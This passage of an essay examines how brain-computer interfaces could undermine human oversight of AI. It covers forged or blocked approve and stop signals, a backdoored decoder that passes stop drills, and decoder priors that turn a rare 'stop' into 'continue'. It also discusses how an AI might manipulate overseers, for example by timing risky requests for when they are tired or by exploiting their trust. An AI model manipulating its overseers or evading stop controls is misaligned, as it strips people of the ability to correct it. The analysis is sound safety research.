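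They ran the model for 27 simulated seconds, to represent a mouse walking through a maze, and counted how often the neurons fired. Early in the run, an attack that stimulated some neurons at random and silenced others did the most damage, reducing firing by almost 12 percent. Later, an attack that stimulated neurons one after another did the most damage, reducing firing by about 9 percent. Stimulating neurons can reduce firing overall because a neuron's response depends on its own recent activity and on its neighbours. An attack could therefore have effects that the attacker did not intend.

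These percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in a living brain. No map of real connections was detailed enough to use, so the team took the model's wiring from an artificial neural network trained to solve the maze. Unlike a living brain, the model could not adapt its wiring. The simulation also assumed that the attacker already controlled the stimulation, so it did not test how hard it would be to break in.

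The model also could not represent what an animal would see, feel or decide, so a 12 percent fall in firing does not mean 12 percent worse vision. *Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity* hypothesizes that overstimulation might recreate or worsen epilepsy, and that silencing neurons might recreate conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. The article calls for tests on more realistic networks and in living animals.

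### Limits on stimulation

Authentication is the first defence against brainjacking, and signed updates prevent an attacker from replacing the implant's software. If both fail, the implant's circuits could still limit the damage by enforcing a maximum level of stimulation, regardless of the software's commands.

A limit of this kind is simple enough that engineers could formally verify its design, which means proving mathematically that it does what it is meant to do. Bagley and colleagues consider formal verification essential for BCI software wherever possible.

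Hard limits on stimulation would not fully protect patients. Stimulation strong enough to treat one patient might harm another, and a new drug can change what is safe for the same person. A maximum also cannot stop an attacker from switching the device off, which can hurt the patient. None of the studies described here measured how much protection such limits would provide, so the case for them rests on engineering judgement.

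### Loss of service

Disrupting a BCI can be much easier than controlling it. In a demonstration by the security firm IOActive (2016), a researcher remotely crashed three programs used to record or transmit EEG and said that techniques from the 1990s still worked.

Criminals would have a reason to attack a stimulator or a prosthetic limb if they could block it with ransomware and demand payment. Bagley and colleagues report that ransomware attackers have been shifting towards victims who can pay a lot, which could make companies with many implant users attractive targets. Paying might not help, since the decryption keys criminals provide do not always work. As a defence, Bagley and colleagues favour letting a device run only software that a security team has approved in advance. This is more practical for an implant with a few fixed functions than for the user's phone.

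### Approving and stopping an AI

If an overseer approves or rejects an AI system's proposed actions through a BCI, an attacker who could forge signals as precisely as Armengol-Urpi and colleagues did with the virtual keyboard could issue an approval. A cruder attack that reduced the decoder to guessing would also be dangerous, because with only two possible answers, about half of the harmful actions the overseer tried to reject would go ahead.

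Asking for a second confirmation through the same BCI would reduce the number to about 5 if the errors were independent, but an attacker who could forge the first approval could also forge the second. Confirming on a separate keyboard would be slower but safer, because the attacker would have to compromise both devices.

A backdoored decoder could pass every test of the stop command and then fail when the attacker used the trigger. Regular drills are a sensible way to find ordinary faults, but they would miss the backdoor and give the organisation false confidence. If the system relied on the overseer's automatic response to errors, the overseer might notice a dangerous step while the AI received a signal that nothing was wrong.

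Unwanted stimulation could impair the overseer rather than alter their commands. Colleagues would notice a seizure and could take over if they had the authority and the means to stop the AI. Confusion or a change of mood would be harder to detect, because the BCI might still accurately transmit what the overseer wanted at that moment.

If an AI works until someone tells it to stop, an attacker can keep it running by blocking the signal. Engineers can instead make the AI work only while it keeps receiving permission. It then halts if the connection fails, but an attacker who can forge or replay signals could keep sending permission after the overseer has withdrawn it. Researchers have both crashed EEG software and forged EEG signals on real equipment, so an overseer who used a headset would need a second way to stop the AI under either arrangement.

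## When an AI interprets the user's intentions

Even without an attacker, a BCI can send a command that its user never meant, partly because the best decoders rely on an AI model of what people usually say or do. Developers plan to use more AI assistance of this kind. OpenAI, an investor in Merge Labs, wrote that future interfaces would benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" and "adapt to individuals". But an AI that interprets intent also determines part of the command, which is a problem for oversight because an approval or refusal is useful only if it comes from the overseer.

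### Whose command it is

Under Jiang's standard, decoded activity becomes a person's message only when the person selects, recognises and authorises it. This suggests that a command is the user's own if the user had decided on that action and accepted the version the machine carried out.

In Bashkansky's scene from 2027, a headband automatically sends the wearer's thoughts to an AI agent, and those thoughts differ a great deal in how well they meet this test. When the wearer decides to make a short slideshow for teammates, the agent starts on it. That is a deliberate command, although nobody checked the wording. When the wearer wonders whether spherical harmonics, a mathematical tool, might be useful after all, the agent starts on that too, although this is only a passing thought rather than a request.

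When the wearer thinks about the next day's lunch, the agent infers a wish the wearer did not have in mind and decides to update a chart before that lunch. The instruction to relabel a chart's legend began as real confusion, but a language model supplied the rest of the command.

The worst outcome in the scene is some unwanted work. If an overseer wore the same headband and briefly wondered whether a risky plan might be acceptable after all, the AI could mistake that thought for approval.

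Matt Angle of Paradromics expects a BCI to order food for a hungry user, which would also mean acting on an inferred wish. He told Forlini that it would "deduce the next reasonable thing", and that people could one day direct robots and AI agents by thought. His company's current implant is used for something much closer to ordinary speech. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant had chosen her own words, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. A BCI that deduced what an overseer wanted would be risky, because part of an overseer's job is to object to plans that only look reasonable.

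Some people with brain implants already use language models to complete what they write. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, cannot speak because of ALS, and he had the chatbot Grok draft his replies on the social network X. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he wrote in a message quoted by CAFE. If he read each draft and chose to post it, the replies pass the test. Sending drafts automatically removes that step. According to *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025), the boundary between the user's intention and the AI's action "may become almost invisible" when an AI layer continuously reads brain signals and acts on them.

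### Brain signals and likely sentences

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech decoder that a man with ALS used at home for more than 3,800 hours. When he tries to speak, 256 electrodes in his motor cortex record the activity. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the recording into a probability for each phoneme, a basic speech sound such as the "k" in "cat". Language models then search a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for sequences that fit those sounds and are likely in English.

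Words appear on the screen as he speaks. When he finishes, the software decodes the whole utterance again, and a large language model rescores the leading candidates. The final sentence can therefore differ from the one he watched appear.

In principle, the decoder is looking for the sentence with the highest value of

P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the neural evidence, or how well the recording fits the sentence. The second is the prior, or how likely the sentence was before anyone looked at the recording. When the recording fits several sentences about equally well, the prior determines which one is most probable.

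Engineers can give the language model's prior more or less weight, and weak signals favour giving it more. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues, 2026) reports decoding words that people heard or imagined, using MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Compared with heard speech, imagined speech was decoded best with more weight on the language model, and the model improved accuracy more. More of the output is therefore likely to come from the model when speech is quieter and more private.

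Restricting the vocabulary also acts as a prior, because it gives every excluded word a probability of zero. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* lists one implant user's word error rate as 9.1 percent with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8 percent with 125,000 words. Decoding was more accurate with the smaller vocabulary, but she could not have used it to say any word outside those 50.

Some of the recent progress in speech BCIs therefore comes from better guessing. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) cites earlier work that found much of the improvement on a standard test of brain-to-text decoding came from language modelling, not from extracting more from the brain. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* warns that language models can pull the output towards probable text and away from what the user intended. The review adds that nobody yet knows how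 often this happens in everyday use.

Bashkansky compares the method to satellite navigation in a city, where a noisy GPS signal becomes useful once the software combines it with a map and a planned route. The comparison also shows the weakness of the method, because software that relies heavily on the planned route is most likely to be wrong when the driver leaves it.

### "Stop" against "continue"

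An invented example shows how a strong prior can outweigh a correct brain signal. At each checkpoint in an AI's work, an overseer means either "continue" or "stop". The overseer has meant "stop" 2 percent of the time so far, so the decoder uses that figure as its prior. The decoder now detects a pattern of brain activity that occurs 50 percent of the time when the overseer means "stop" and 10 percent of the time when the overseer means "continue".

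The pattern is five times as likely under "stop". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(stop | pattern) = (0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 9 percent

So the decoder outputs "continue", with 91 percent confidence, although the brain signal favoured "stop".

The decoder is working correctly. If the 2 percent figure is accurate, the overseer means "continue" in 91 percent of the cases where this pattern appears, and a decoder that ignored the prior would make more mistakes. But overall accuracy is a poor goal, because a decoder that always output "continue" would be right 98 percent of the time and would never stop anything. A prior for objections based on ordinary days is also too low when the AI proposes something dangerous, since the overseer is most likely to object then.

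Now suppose the system displays "continue" and asks the overseer to confirm or change it by looking at one of two buttons. The overseer chooses "stop". If such choices are right 99 times in 100, whichever answer the overseer means, this evidence favours "stop" by 99 to 1. The odds of "stop" to "continue" had been 10 to 98, so they become

(10 / 98) × 99 ≈ 10 to 1

The probability of "stop" is now about 91 percent, and the AI halts.

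Asking again through the same weak decoder would do much less. Even if the errors were independent, a second reading as strong as the first would raise the probability of "stop" to only 34 percent, and getting it above half would take a third reading.

Engineers could instead keep the probabilities and change the rule for acting on them. If missing a real "stop" is more than about ten times as bad as an unnecessary pause, the AI should pause at a probability of 9 percent. In this example, it would pause unnecessarily about ten times for every real "stop" it caught. It would still miss the half of real "stops" that don't produce the pattern.

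### Help with cursors and robotic arms

The argument for letting AI interpret intentions is strongest when the brain signal is poor and the user has few alternatives. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a test with four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down. They wore EEG caps, and a decoder turned their brain signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. An AI copilot sharing control with the user tracked the decoded movements and helped to complete them.

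In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they moved four blocks to marked positions with the robotic arm. All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with its help and could not complete the task without it. His cursor control improved fourfold, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025).

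The supplement to the study, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), also gives results for a simpler test in which participants had to move a single block:

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
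| Unimpaired participant H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

These are large gains, though the paralysed man still failed more than two-thirds of the time. The copilot also needs a usable signal. The researchers tried the system for a day with two more people with paralysis, but could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue.

The copilot inferred fairly little about the user's intentions. A camera located the blocks and the marked positions, and when the user steered the arm to within 2.54 centimetres of either, the arm automatically picked up or put down the block. An earlier version also used the direction of movement to infer where the user was steering the arm. In the paralysed man's first few runs with four blocks, that version once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put one down on a target the arm had reached.

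The researchers chose all the goals, and the copilot could see them. The study therefore does not show how a copilot would respond to a user who wants something unexpected, such as an overseer who refuses a plan that looks routine.

People who cannot speak gain much more than a faster cursor. Before his implant, the man in Card's study communicated at 6 to 7 words a minute, through expert interpreters or with a head-controlled mouse. With the BCI he averaged 56, produced nearly two million words and kept a full-time job. Without its language models, the system would output only uncertain speech sounds.

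Help from AI can also make a BCI less tiring. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, an editorial introducing recent research, reports that giving robots more autonomy can significantly reduce the user's workload without reducing accuracy. But *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites research in which users preferred to have more control, even though highly automated systems outperformed direct brain control.

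### Steering without knowing it

Some BCIs need no commands. *Visualization and workload with implicit fNIRS-based BCI* calls a BCI implicit if it recognises the user's brain state and adapts without the user intending it to, as a screen adjusts its brightness to the light in the room.

In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (2016), Zander, Krol and colleagues used this approach to steer a cursor. Participants watched the cursor jump between points on a grid with a target in one corner. They pressed a key to indicate whether each jump was acceptable, but the software used only their EEG. Within about a fifth of a second of each jump, the brain's response varied with how far the jump had deviated from the direction of the target. The software classified each response as favourable or unfavourable, and made the cursor more likely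 to repeat directions that had drawn favourable responses.

Sixteen people took part in this stage. On a grid of 16 points, the cursor typically needed 27 jumps to reach the target when it moved at random, 13 when brain responses guided it and 10 in a simulation with perfect feedback. On a grid of 36 points, the figures were 90, 23 and 14. On the larger grid, brain responses therefore achieved

(90 − 23) / (90 − 14) ≈ 88 percent

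of the possible improvement. The participants did not know that they were influencing the cursor.

The participants had agreed to the recording, however, and were consciously judging every jump against a goal that the researchers had given them. The software therefore recovered an assigned goal rather than a secret wish. Although the cursor's jumps served that goal, none was the participant's own command, because nobody had chosen or approved it in advance.

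Zander and colleagues warn that relying on automatic, unconscious responses could undermine informed consent, and argue that users should always be fully informed about what such a system is trying to do. Katharina Jung wrote in her press release on the experiment that it was still unknown whether people could suppress the responses if they wanted to.

The exact meaning of the responses is also unclear. A jump might produce a strong response because it is wrong or only because it stands out. *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, the German research funder DFG's page on the follow-up project, lists a 2019 paper that found first indications of separate brain processes for the two. An overseer can be surprised by a good plan and unsurprised by a bad one, so a system that confused surprise with disapproval would report the wrong verdict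 in both cases.

### Feeling in control

Users could catch misread commands more easily if they could feel which actions were their own. *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) tested this feeling in 15 healthy people who moved a cursor left or right by imagining that they were clasping one hand. After each attempt, they said whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

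In the first of two experiments, participants said they had been in control in 84 percent of attempts when the cursor followed the decoded signal without added delay. This fell to 58 percent with a delay of 3.75 seconds, and to between 20 and 34 percent when the researchers reversed the cursor's direction. In some attempts across both experiments, the cursor moved at random, regardless of the brain signal. Participants still said they had been in control in 39 percent of these attempts on average, though individuals differed widely.

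Participants' answers depended on whether the cursor went where they wanted. How well the decoder had read their brain activity explained almost none of the remaining variation. By the same logic, an overseer who wanted an AI to continue, and saw it continue, might feel in command even if the decoder had ignored the brain signal. Evans and colleagues tested people with little practice and note that skilled users might rely more on internal signals.

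Other experiments have produced a false sense of control. According to *Mine Works Better*, which reviews several of them, feedback that exaggerated people's success helped those who had controlled the BCI poorly but made better performers worse afterwards. A copilot that corrects mistakes without telling the user might have a similar effect.

People don't always claim too much credit, though. In interviews for *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven users of a consumer headset reported only partial or low control. One thought "an algorithm or an artificial intelligence" might have been controlling the keys.

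Users can judge errors more reliably when they know exactly what they were trying to say. The man in Card's study rated every sentence, with instructions to count even "cat" for "cats" as a mistake. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3 percent correct as first decoded and corrected another 12.9 percent himself. He rated 26.1 percent mostly correct and the remaining 8 percent or so incorrect. By "mostly correct" he meant that at least about two-thirds of the words were right. The study's headline figure of 92 percent "at least mostly correct" includes the sentences he had corrected.

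Other people would have trouble spotting some of these errors. He rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" mostly correct. It is odd but grammatical, and only he knew which words were wrong. The system also retrained itself on sentences he had marked correct, so an error he overlooked could teach the decoder to repeat it.

### The price of checking

*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* recommends clear controls for starting, stopping, confirming and vetoing, so that a model's predictions do not override the user's intentions. Each of these controls takes time, but the amount depends heavily on how much of the command the AI supplied.

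Card's participant averaged about 10.7 words a sentence, which at 56 words a minute takes roughly 11.5 seconds. He could select a button by looking at it for 0.5 to 1 second. Confirming a sentence in this way would therefore add

0.5 / 11.5 ≈ 4 percent to 1 / 11.5 ≈ 9 percent

to the time he spent speaking. He would also have to wait for the final text, which took a median of 1.8 seconds with the newer decoder. Even so, the cost is small compared with the gain from 7 words a minute to 56.

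Bashkansky's wearer would lose much more. Reading the 22-word instruction about relabelling the chart would take about 5 seconds at 250 words a minute, half as long as the thoughts it came from. The wearer has to read the instruction as if someone else had written it and then decide whether to agree, while the man in Card's study only has to compare the text with a sentence he already has in mind. Confirming every jump in Zander's experiment would defeat the purpose of implicit control.

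A veto is faster than a confirmation because the system goes ahead unless the user objects. But silence then counts as consent, so a distracted user would approve everything. A sensible compromise is to require confirmation for consequential approvals but not for stopping the system, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than an unwanted action.

The system could also show how uncertain it is, for example by displaying "continue 91%, stop 9%" or by marking words that came mainly from the language model. The overseer could then concentrate on doubtful commands. The display would not reveal mistakes the system made with high confidence, and the percentages would mislead if the prior were wrong. None of the experiments above measured how much such a display would help.

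Engineers can also let the AI act on its own only to prevent harm. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found that designers had mainly combined brain signals with a machine's own sensors for emergency stopping, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. A wheelchair that stops by itself before hitting a wall overrides its user, but the user can usually see the override and correct it.

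The separate stop control that an overseer needs as protection against attackers would help here too, with almost no loss of speed. It should bypass the decoder and its prior, so that a rare "stop" isn't misread as "continue" because the user has usually chosen to continue. A person with severe paralysis may have few ways to operate such a control without the decoder, although Card's participant could switch off his cursor control by looking at a button. A healthy overseer could keep a physical button within reach.

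## Whether a brain link gives AI new ways to manipulate its overseers

A stop button doesn't help if the AI has persuaded its overseer not to press it. Encryption and signed updates protect a decision on its way from the brain to the machine, but manipulation happens earlier, while the person is still deciding. AI systems can already change people's minds through text alone, so the question is how much a BCI would add to that ability.

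### Manipulation, persuasion, coercion and error

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it. Suppose an AI asks its overseer to approve a risky change to its own software. If it convinces the overseer with accurate reasons, that is persuasion. If it threatens to shut down a hospital's computers unless the overseer agrees, that is coercion, because the overseer's judgement still works but every option is bad. If it passes on a false test result because a sensor was faulty, that is an honest error, even though the overseer ends up with a false belief. If it plays on the overseer's guilt about holding up colleagues, most people would call it manipulation.

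Philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes several competing theories. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers an AI that calls a plan "99 percent safe" because "a 1 percent chance of disaster" would get fewer approvals. It excludes nagging and guilt trips because the target usually notices them.

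Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. On Robert Noggle's 1996 account, the manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. Nagging is again hard to fit into this account, but it fits better if manipulation is understood as pressure. The standard example of such pressure is a patient who is not convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Noggle has since argued that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, since a person who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgement. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case.

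Most of these theories assume a manipulator with intentions, and it is disputed whether an AI has any. Michael Klenk's theory assumes less. He argues that manipulators are negligent because they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals good reasons to the other person. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates intent from incentives, covertness and harm. Engineers can then ask whether an AI's training rewards it for influencing people, even if they don't know what, if anything, the AI intends.

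### Waiting until the overseer is tired

A harder case is an AI that submits its riskiest requests when its overseer is tired. The requests are truthful, and the AI did not cause the tiredness.

The theories differ on this case. It is clearly hidden influence if the overseer doesn't know why the request arrived at six in the evening. It is not pressure, because the overseer loses nothing by refusing. It is less clear whether it is trickery, because the AI creates no false belief but does rely on the overseer paying too little attention to what matters. It would be manipulation under Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, which includes playing on a person's supposed weakness. It is also manipulation under the definition used here, since the timing makes approval more likely only because the overseer's judgement is weaker, and it gives the overseer no reason to approve.

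An AI that deliberately makes a request when its overseer is tired is not excused by the fact that requests have to arrive at some time and overseers are often tired. Some people defend nudges, small design choices that steer people without forcing them, on similar grounds, arguing that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway car who uses the unavoidable bumping between passengers as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. He is still at fault because he did it deliberately, even though some bumping was inevitable.

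The timing of a request is manipulative if the AI uses information about the overseer's alertness to weaken the overseer's judgment. An AI that saves its riskiest requests for the hours when the overseer is most alert uses the same information, but it is not manipulating anyone because it helps the overseer judge well. An AI that sends each request as soon as it is ready may happen to send a risky one at the end of a shift, but this is poor scheduling rather than manipulation.

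The most realistic case lies between deliberate timing and chance. An AI rewarded for approvals during training might learn to send requests late in the day because more of them got through. Klenk's theory would still count this as manipulation, even though nobody designed it and the AI may have nothing like a plan. That view is also the most practical one for an organisation, which can check whether risky requests cluster at bad times but has no reliable way to check an AI's intentions.

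### Ten thousand people and a chatbot

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind researchers on how an AI can manipulate people through text alone. The experiments used the company's Gemini 3 Pro model and involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with the AI, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side.

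In half of these conversations, the researchers told the AI to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other half, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants stated their views again and could act on them, for example by signing a petition or risking part of their bonus.

On public policy, both versions of the AI beat the cards at strengthening people's views, changing their minds and getting them to sign petitions, but not at getting them to donate money. The AI did best on investments, where both versions also persuaded more people to stake their bonus. It did worst on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened existing preferences less than the cards did, though the version with those instructions changed more minds. The supplement cards, which the researchers presented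 as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of the difference.

The AI told to manipulate people was usually no better than the other version at changing what they believed or did, even though it used manipulative tactics more often. In the conversations about policy, 30.3 percent of its replies contained such a tactic, compared with 8.8 percent of the other version's. People changed less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made.

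Much of an AI's ability to manipulate its overseers may come from ordinary argument. Akbulut and colleagues cite a large 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that an AI's political persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts it supplied, rather than on the model's size or how well it tailored its messages. Lin and colleagues found something similar in 2025 when AI systems argued with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In other experiments, AI was more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade.

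It is hard to say what this means for oversight, because the participants were crowd-workers with little at stake, who talked to the AI once about a product or policy they had no duty to check. A professional overseer would know that the AI gains from approval and might be more suspicious, but one who had worked with the same AI for a year might trust it out of habit. The effects also varied so much by topic, and between India and the two Western countries, that nobody can assume they carry over to the approval of software changes.

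### Too much trust in automated advice

An overseer can approve a bad plan even if the AI is not trying to influence anyone. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. A person may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

The bias toward deferring to an AI is hard to correct because deference is often reasonable. If an AI's safety summaries are wrong once in 500 times, an overseer who checks 20 a day will go 25 working days, on average, between errors. After five weeks of careful checking that finds nothing, most people will check less carefully. An AI trying to get a false summary accepted would benefit from this trust without having to create it.

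Overseers need a way to refuse an AI's advice, but this alone does not prevent manipulation. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, argues that people linked to AI must be able to override it unconditionally. In her example, missiles are approaching and the AI suggests a response, which the user must be able to accept or reject in time. But a user with only seconds to decide and no information except what the AI has supplied has little basis for rejecting its advice.

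### From incentive to influence

The argument that a BCI would make all this worse starts with the AI's incentives. Researchers draw them as a diagram of causes and effects, which in the case of an overseer looks like this:

AI's message → overseer's belief → approval → AI's reward

An AI has an incentive to influence an overseer's belief if it can change that belief and doing so raises its reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a system with little effect on people probably won't have this incentive, but one that can influence them easily often will. A brain-computer interface (BCI) that made influence easier would therefore increase both the AI's ability to manipulate and its incentive to do so. With or without a BCI, developers could weaken the incentive by rewarding the AI for accurate reports instead of approvals.

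An AI with an incentive to manipulate people will not necessarily do so. Akbulut's team gave the AI its hidden goal, so their results do not show how often an AI would develop one by itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs, at least briefly, during everyday conversations about advice.

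Even if the incentive is real, a BCI increases the risk of manipulation only if it gives the AI knowledge or access that a screen and keyboard do not, and the AI can use this to change the overseer's decisions without anyone noticing in time. Published accounts suggest several kinds of knowledge or access a BCI might add, but the evidence for them is very uneven.

### Knowing the overseer's state

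People have always adapted their requests to other people's moods, and an AI that read tiredness from brain signals would do the same with better information. It is uncertain how much that information would help. The nearest comparison is research on tailored messages, whose results Akbulut and colleagues describe as conflicting. In 2024 Matz and colleagues found that AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when the AI matched them to a person's psychological profile, but Hackenburg's team found that personalisation had only small effects. Tiredness may matter more than personality because it affects how well a person checks a message as well as how appealing they find it.

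Some invented figures give a sense of scale. Take the earlier example of an overseer whose attention lapses 5 percent of the time, where about 23 percent of the moments the detector flags are real lapses. Assume that the overseer misses 10 percent of dangerous requests when attentive and 50 percent during a lapse. If requests arrive at random, the overseer misses

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 12 percent

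of the dangerous ones. If they arrive only at flagged moments, the figure is

0.77 × 10% + 0.23 × 50% ≈ 19 percent

That is a serious increase from an unreliable detector, though an AI could get part of it without any brain data.

niplav considers an AI that can read from the brain but not write to it much less dangerous, because it could not take control of the person directly. It would still learn about human psychology faster than one that sees only text. The lessons might also outlast the BCI, since an AI could use what it had learned from wearers on people who had never worn one.

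### Stimulation, mood and learning

Brain stimulation would be a new form of influence because it bypasses the senses. Deep brain stimulators can cause side effects such as depression and confusion, which shows that stimulation can disturb someone's judgement, but not that anyone could use it to steer a judgement towards a chosen conclusion.

In *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction*, Meijer, Carpino and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with 25 healthy volunteers. They tested whether ultrasound aimed at the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in fear, would change how people learn about threats. Participants saw pictures of snakes. Some pictures came with a mild electric shock half the time, and others never did. The researchers measured how much each participant's skin sweated in response to the pictures, which shows whether the body has learned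 to expect a shock. Each participant learned one set of pictures with ultrasound and another with a sham treatment that made the same sound.

Participants were slower to learn which pictures were dangerous when they received ultrasound. The average difference between the two treatments was 0.6 times the standard deviation of that difference across participants (Cohen's d = 0.60). If the differences followed a bell curve, about 73 percent of people would learn more slowly with ultrasound. When the shocks stopped, participants also lost their fear of the pictures from the ultrasound condition sooner (d = 0.56). A second group of 25 received ultrasound to the hippocampus, a nearby structure important for memory, and learned normally, so the effect seems to be specific to the amygdala.

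The effect was also temporary. By the end of the learning stage, participants responded to the threatening pictures about as strongly as they did with the sham treatment. Meijer and colleagues had predicted that the effect would peak late in learning, but it peaked early. They had also expected it to change how well participants retained the fear, and it did not.

One result shows how hard it would be to produce a particular belief. Participants' sweat responses showed that they learned the threat more slowly with ultrasound, but when later asked how likely the shocks had been, they overestimated the risk from the threatening pictures they had seen with it (d = 0.43). Someone trying to make a person less cautious might therefore slow the physical response but leave the person overestimating the danger.

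The experiment studied fear and did not test trust in advice. Approving an AI's plan involves language, memory, professional habits and other people's opinions, and it is hard to predict how a small delay in learning to fear a picture would affect these. The result still shows that stimulation from outside the head can change a kind of emotional learning in healthy people, which makes the worry harder to dismiss as science fiction.

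### The studies behind "more trusting"

Bagley and colleagues go further than this evidence when they suggest that a BCI could make its user "more trusting". Of the five works they cite in support, three are experiments, and none of those tested trust.

Two of the experiments recorded brain activity without trying to change it. In *Rate and noise in human amygdala drive increased exploration in aversive learning*, Reitich-Stolero, Aberg and colleagues (2025) recorded single neurons while people learned by trial and error how to win points and avoid losing them. Neurons in the amygdala and temporal cortex changed their activity before a person decided to explore an alternative. People explored more when trying to avoid losses, and noisier activity in the amygdala contributed to this. This willingness to try something else is different from a willingness to believe someone.

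Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) studied mice in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. According to *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, which reuses the data, the recordings cover 279 brain areas in 139 mice, all doing the same visual task of choosing left or right. Such a map may eventually help explain how brains make decisions, but it is of little use for working out how to change a person's decision.

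The third experiment did interfere with the brain. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) used drugs and genetic methods to switch off a small area on one side of the brain in four monkeys. This biased the monkeys' decisions about what they saw. The bias faded while the area was still switched off, which suggests that the rest of the brain had compensated.

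Of the three works, this one best supports the claim that interference can bias a choice, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the bias would last. An overseer makes decisions for months, so a short-lived bias would matter mainly if it coincided with an important decision. The other two works, published in 2011 and 2015, deal with reward and decision-making in the frontal cortex and with how neurons adapt their coding of choices.

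Bagley and colleagues may still be right that a shift in mood or alertness would be enough, but such a crude change would be less useful to a manipulator. A less anxious overseer might approve a dangerous plan, or might feel more comfortable making others wait while they reread it. The claim about trust is best treated as an untested hypothesis.

### Ideas that feel like one's own

An overseer who reads a recommendation on a screen can see that the AI wrote it, and so can be on guard against it. Some supporters of augmentation hope to make the AI's ideas feel like the person's own. In a passage that niplav quotes, Tim Urban explains Musk's idea that when an AI solves a problem for a person linked to it, the person will think "Aha! I got it" and give the AI no credit. Disagreeing with the AI would feel like an internal debate.

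Urban sees this as the attraction of the merge, but it would be a serious defect for an overseer, whose job is to judge the AI's ideas from the outside. If the AI used it to win approvals, it would also fit Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation almost perfectly, because the overseer could not easily detect the influence.

No existing device can put an idea into someone's head in this way. A weaker version of the problem is closer, because language models already complete what people with implants are trying to say, and people can't always tell which outcomes they caused. In Evans's cursor experiments, participants felt in control of 39 percent of the movements that were random. An overseer could similarly mistake a phrase the decoder supplied for their own, and then defend it. Researchers could use current equipment to study whether people do this with decoded speech.

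Philosophers who write about free will have long imagined a more extreme case, in which a neuroscientist reprograms most of a person's beliefs and desires. They usually conclude that the victim no longer acts freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation, and raises the question of whether ordinary manipulation might also take away some freedom and responsibility, which few philosophers have studied. The answer would matter to an organisation that holds its overseers responsible for whatever they approve, because an overseer under hidden influence might deserve only part of the blame.

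### Constant contact and dependence

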